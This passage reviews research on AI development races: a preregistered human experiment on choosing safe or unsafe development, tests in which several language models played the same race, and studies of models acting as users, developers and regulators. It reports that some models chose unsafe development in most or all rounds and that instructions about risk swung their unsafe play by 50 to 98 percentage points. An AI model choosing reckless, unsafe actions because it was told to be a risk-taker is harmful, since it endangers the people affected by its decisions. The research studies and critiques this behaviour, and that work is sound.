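A combined model would have to make each developer's reward depend on its rivals' progress and let disasters affect people who never adopted the technology. Its regulators would have to pay for inspections and catch unsafe work before the race ended. It would also need competing governments, which may be lenient with their own developers. Alalawi and colleagues suggest modelling groups of countries that copy each other's rules while developers move to whichever group suits them best. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* lists the joint evolution of AI development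 and regulation, including arms races between laboratories, among its open problems.

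## Do people and language models race as the models predict?

The race models assume that developers either work out their best move or copy whatever has worked for others. Researchers have only recently begun to test whether anyone plays this way. In an online experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han had pairs of people race each other for small sums of money. They later ran the same race with language models as part of a larger team.

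### How the experiment worked

Each participant played a company competing with one rival for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They could see each other's past moves, earnings, progress and accumulated risk. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last, which gives an average of nine rounds.

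The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Each round also paid a few pence, with more for unsafe development. At the end, the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a 60% maximum, for example, a winner who had been unsafe in three rounds out of nine had a 20% chance of losing everything. Players who tied faced the same risk, but losers faced none, no matter how often they had chosen unsafe development.

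The table gives a player's expected points if both players make the same kind of move throughout.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 5 | 109 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 5 | 49 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 5 | 12 | 7 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, a player does better by being unsafe whatever the rival does, and the pair does slightly better too. At 60% and 90%, each player does best by matching the other. If always-safe and always-unsafe players are equally common, the safe ones earn more when the maximum risk is above about 66%. In a population where players copy those who are more successful, safety should therefore have the advantage at 90% but not at 60%.

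Players can also mix safe and unsafe moves. Against a rival that is always safe, one unsafe move is enough to finish half a step ahead and win the whole prize. In a nine-round race, that move adds a 10% risk of a setback when the maximum risk is at its highest level, and about 7% at the middle level. Players in all three groups therefore have a strong incentive to make one unsafe move.

### The planned tests

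Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses in May 2024, before collecting any data. They expected people to be safer at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk, which they measured by offering a choice of six gambles, to influence how often that player was unsafe.

The data supported neither hypothesis. Participants chose unsafe development 56% of the time at both risk levels. A large effect of risk is unlikely, but the true difference could be as large as about six percentage points in either direction, or somewhat more because partners influence each other. The choice of gamble did not predict unsafe play either.

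The researchers then added the 10% group, whose members chose unsafe development 64% of the time. In a simple comparison, this rate is only just significantly higher than in each of the other two groups (p = 0.049 for both), but the comparison treats partners as if they acted independently. The groups also took part on different dates, and South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but only 23% of the 60% group. The difference is no longer significant in regressions that account for pairs and nationality.

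### Following a rival

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round on. This analysis is exploratory, so its findings need confirmation in new data.

They used logistic regressions, which estimate how each factor changes the odds of an unsafe choice. The table shows the coefficients from their fullest version, with standard errors in brackets. The third column shows how each factor would affect a player who otherwise had a 50% chance of making an unsafe choice.

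| Factor | Coefficient | 50% becomes | Where it is significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival was unsafe in the last round | 0.61 (0.19) | 65% | All the exploratory regressions that include it |
| One step further ahead | −0.30 (0.15) | 43% | Only the fullest version |
| Player's first move was unsafe | 0.22 (0.12) | 55% | Only the version without past moves and position |
| Player was unsafe in the last round | −0.19 (0.19) | 45% | None of the exploratory regressions |

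The first two coefficients and the last apply when the player's other recent circumstances were neutral. For example, the coefficient for the rival's move applies when the player had just played safe and the gap between the two was average.

The response to a rival is the best supported of these findings. A rival's unsafe move multiplies the odds of an unsafe move in response by about 1.8, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 2.7. In simpler regressions the multiplier is about 2.3. But the preregistered regression, which was designed to test attitudes to risk, gives only about 1.3 and narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057). That regression gives each pair its own baseline, so it measures departures from the pair's usual behaviour. Because the experiment matched strangers at random, a shared habit of unsafe play probably developed through the players' responses to each other. The baseline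 would absorb that part of the effect.

The evidence that people continue as they began is weaker. An unsafe first move raises the odds of later unsafe moves by about a third in the version that leaves out past moves and position, and by about a quarter in the fullest version, where the effect is only marginally significant. In the registered regression, people were significantly less likely to make an unsafe move just after making one themselves.

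Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the fullest regression on the public data and obtained almost identical coefficients, which confirms the calculation but adds no evidence. They also trained a program to predict people's next moves from the risk level, the round, the gap and both players' last moves. Giving safe and unsafe moves equal weight, the program was right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so most of what people did remains unexplained.

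### Does falling behind make people reckless?

The effect of race position is barely significant (p = 0.048) when the regression includes each player's first move, and not significant without it (p = 0.11). The direction of the effect also depends on what happened in the previous round. The next table shows sums of the relevant coefficients from the fullest version of the regression.

| Previous round | Change in the odds of an unsafe move for each step ahead |
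|---|---|
| Both players safe | −26% |
| Only the rival unsafe | −8% |
| Only the player unsafe | +19% |
| Both players unsafe | +23% |

People who had just made a safe move took fewer risks when they were ahead and more when they were behind, while people who had just made an unsafe move did the opposite. One likely reason is that unsafe moves put a player in the lead, so habitual risk-takers are more common among leaders. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that the regressions show associations and don't isolate the effect of one round on the next. Giving randomly chosen players a head start would separate the effect of being ahead from the habits that put a player there.

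### The model fitted afterwards

Han and colleagues' evolutionary model had three strategies: always safe, always unsafe and conditionally safe. But many participants opened with an unsafe move and then responded to their rival. To explain these results, Fernández Domingos and Han added a fourth strategy, in which players start unsafe and then copy their rival.

In Pham and colleagues' reconstruction, the model predicts that if players strongly tend to copy higher earners, 99% of moves will be unsafe at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. In the experiment, 64%, 56% and 56% of people's moves were unsafe, so the share did not change between 60% and 90%, where the model predicts a steep fall.

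The fit improves if players hardly respond to earnings and often try strategies at random. In the best-fitting version, a player who meets someone earning 50 points more copies that person's strategy only 62% of the time, and players pick a random strategy 5% of the time. In the original version, a difference of two points was enough for a 98% chance of copying.

This is limited support for the theory. If earnings had no influence and all four strategies were equally common, half of all moves would be unsafe at every risk level. Adding noise pulls the predictions towards 50%, which is already close to what people did. The researchers also chose the strategies after seeing the data, and could adjust two settings to match three groups. None of the four strategies responds to the gap between the players, so the model cannot explain the finding about falling behind. Its account of learning doesn't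 match the experiment either, since each participant played a single race and could not copy successful players from other pairs.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues reported how seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played this race, each against a copy of itself. Most were the companies' smaller, cheaper models. Each model produced 60 sequences of moves. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe moves was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models. It was 56% for people.

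Responses to risk differ in ways the averages don't show. The table shows the share of unsafe moves by maximum risk for people and for the five models with published figures. The figures for people leave out the first round.

| Player | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
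| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 was unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Its average unsafe rate of 33% implies that it was nearly always safe at 60% risk too. This pattern maximizes the joint earnings of two players who each stick to one kind of move for the whole race. Opus may have calculated this, or it may accept a 10% risk but not a larger one.

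GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average but played differently. In the programs that Pham and colleagues trained to predict moves, the rival's last move carried 48% of the weight for people but only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5, at 51%, was the closest of the seven models to people on this measure, although it was unsafe much less often.

Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, whereas 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three. But 60 runs of one model are more like one person playing 60 times than like a population. Playing against a copy narrows the range further, because two copies in the same position tend to make the same move. The comparison shows that one model cannot stand in for a varied group of people, but not that language models as a whole are less varied than people. Different models' averages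 differ widely.

The models' play depended much more on instructions about risk than people's play did on their attitudes to risk. Pham and colleagues tested seven models, two of them outside the main group, by describing the company's executive as either very cautious or a risk-taker. The risk-taker description raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, the correlation between the chosen gamble and unsafe play was about −0.02. The two measures are not equivalent, because the gamble records an existing attitude and the description is an instruction about how to act.

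### Did the models understand the race?

A language model can give a valid answer without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues checked this with 685 test answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model outside the main group. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and correctly calculated expected earnings 17% of the time.

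Its choices also depended on how the race was presented. When the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and put the same race into different stories, the share of unsafe moves shifted by up to 34 percentage points. The stories made a difference only when P stood for the safe move.

These tests show that a plausible sequence of moves is poor evidence of strategic reasoning. They don't show how well the larger models understood the race, and the main comparison has no similar check for the seven models it covers.

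### Races with three to five players

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five copies of the same model, using GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano.

| Players | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 22% | 84% |

Unsafe play does not rise steadily with the number of players. GPT-5.4-nano played far less safely in the larger races than in the two-player race. But the larger races used different payoffs and longer instructions and had no matching two-player version, so they cannot show whether an extra competitor adds risk.

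The effect of position was inconsistent too. With no description of the executive, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 20% of the time when it led or tied for the lead and 33% when it was last. When the instructions encouraged risk-taking, the figures were 63% and 50%. Pham and colleagues suspect that the order reversed because the copies that take the most risks tend to take the lead. The same problem makes the results for people hard to interpret.

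### Language models as regulators

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, tested two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, in the regulation game of Alalawi and colleagues. Three copies of one model played a user, a developer and a regulator. In some versions, the user adopted AI only if the regulator had a good record.

If users ignore the record, the evolutionary model usually predicts that they will adopt unsafe products while regulators do nothing. In single rounds, GPT-4o mostly refused to adopt as the user. As the regulator, it often enforced the rules, especially when the reward for catching unsafe developers was large.

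With GPT-4o, basing trust on the regulator's record increased adoption, safety and enforcement, even when enforcement was expensive and the evolutionary model predicts a collapse. With Mistral Large, it led to no adoption, safety or enforcement, even when enforcement was cheap and the evolutionary model predicts success. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, while Mistral Large's cooperation dipped and then recovered.

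Buscemi and colleagues suggest that the models mix the payoffs with what they have learned about real companies and regulators, but they did not test this. In a related game with journalists, Balabanova and colleagues found that the same two models mostly chose safety as developers when the press investigated them, and did nothing as regulators, both of which match the theory. However, the instructions told the models to give only their choice, so they had no room to work through a list of 16 possible outcomes. Because the results depend so much on which model is used, they cannot show whether careful users would improve real regulation. Buscemi and colleagues warn against automating the governance of AI.

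### Which claims can these results test?

The experiment is most relevant to models in which developers respond to one another, such as Han and colleagues' model of conditionally safe teams. People chose unsafe moves more often after a rival's unsafe move than after a safe one, which supports the concern that carelessness spreads and suggests that visible restraint may spread too. But more than half of all moves were unsafe, and players could not make agreements or punish each other.

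The results are evidence against the sharp thresholds in the evolutionary models, where a modest change in risk can turn a reckless population into a safe one. People reacted little, if at all, when the risk changed from 60% to 90%. A regulator who relied on the calculated thresholds could therefore overestimate how much more safely developers would act if they had to bear more of the risk.

The finding about falling behind is weak evidence for or against the capable laggard's gamble in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In that paper's model, a state that gambles risks a disaster even while it is behind. In the experiment, a setback harms only the player who has it, and a player who stays behind never has one. Taking risks from behind therefore does a player no harm unless the player catches up, and the same is true of weak teams in the 2013 model.

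The experiment cannot test Emery-Xu and colleagues' claims about information and decisiveness either, because every player could see all of the rival's progress and the player who had gone furthest always won. The size of the prize and the number of human competitors were also fixed, and both players started level.

The low stakes also limit the results. Participants received £2 for taking part and could earn a bonus of at most £5. They might gamble more freely with that bonus than a company would with its survival. They also decided alone, within two minutes, whereas a laboratory has a board, lawyers and staff who can object. Language models had no money at stake, so their choices are better evidence about AI agents with particular instructions than about the companies that build them.

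The experiment would be closer to the 2013 model if a winner's setback also wiped out the loser's earnings. With this small change, researchers could see whether people take more care when the danger is shared, and whether those who are behind still gamble.
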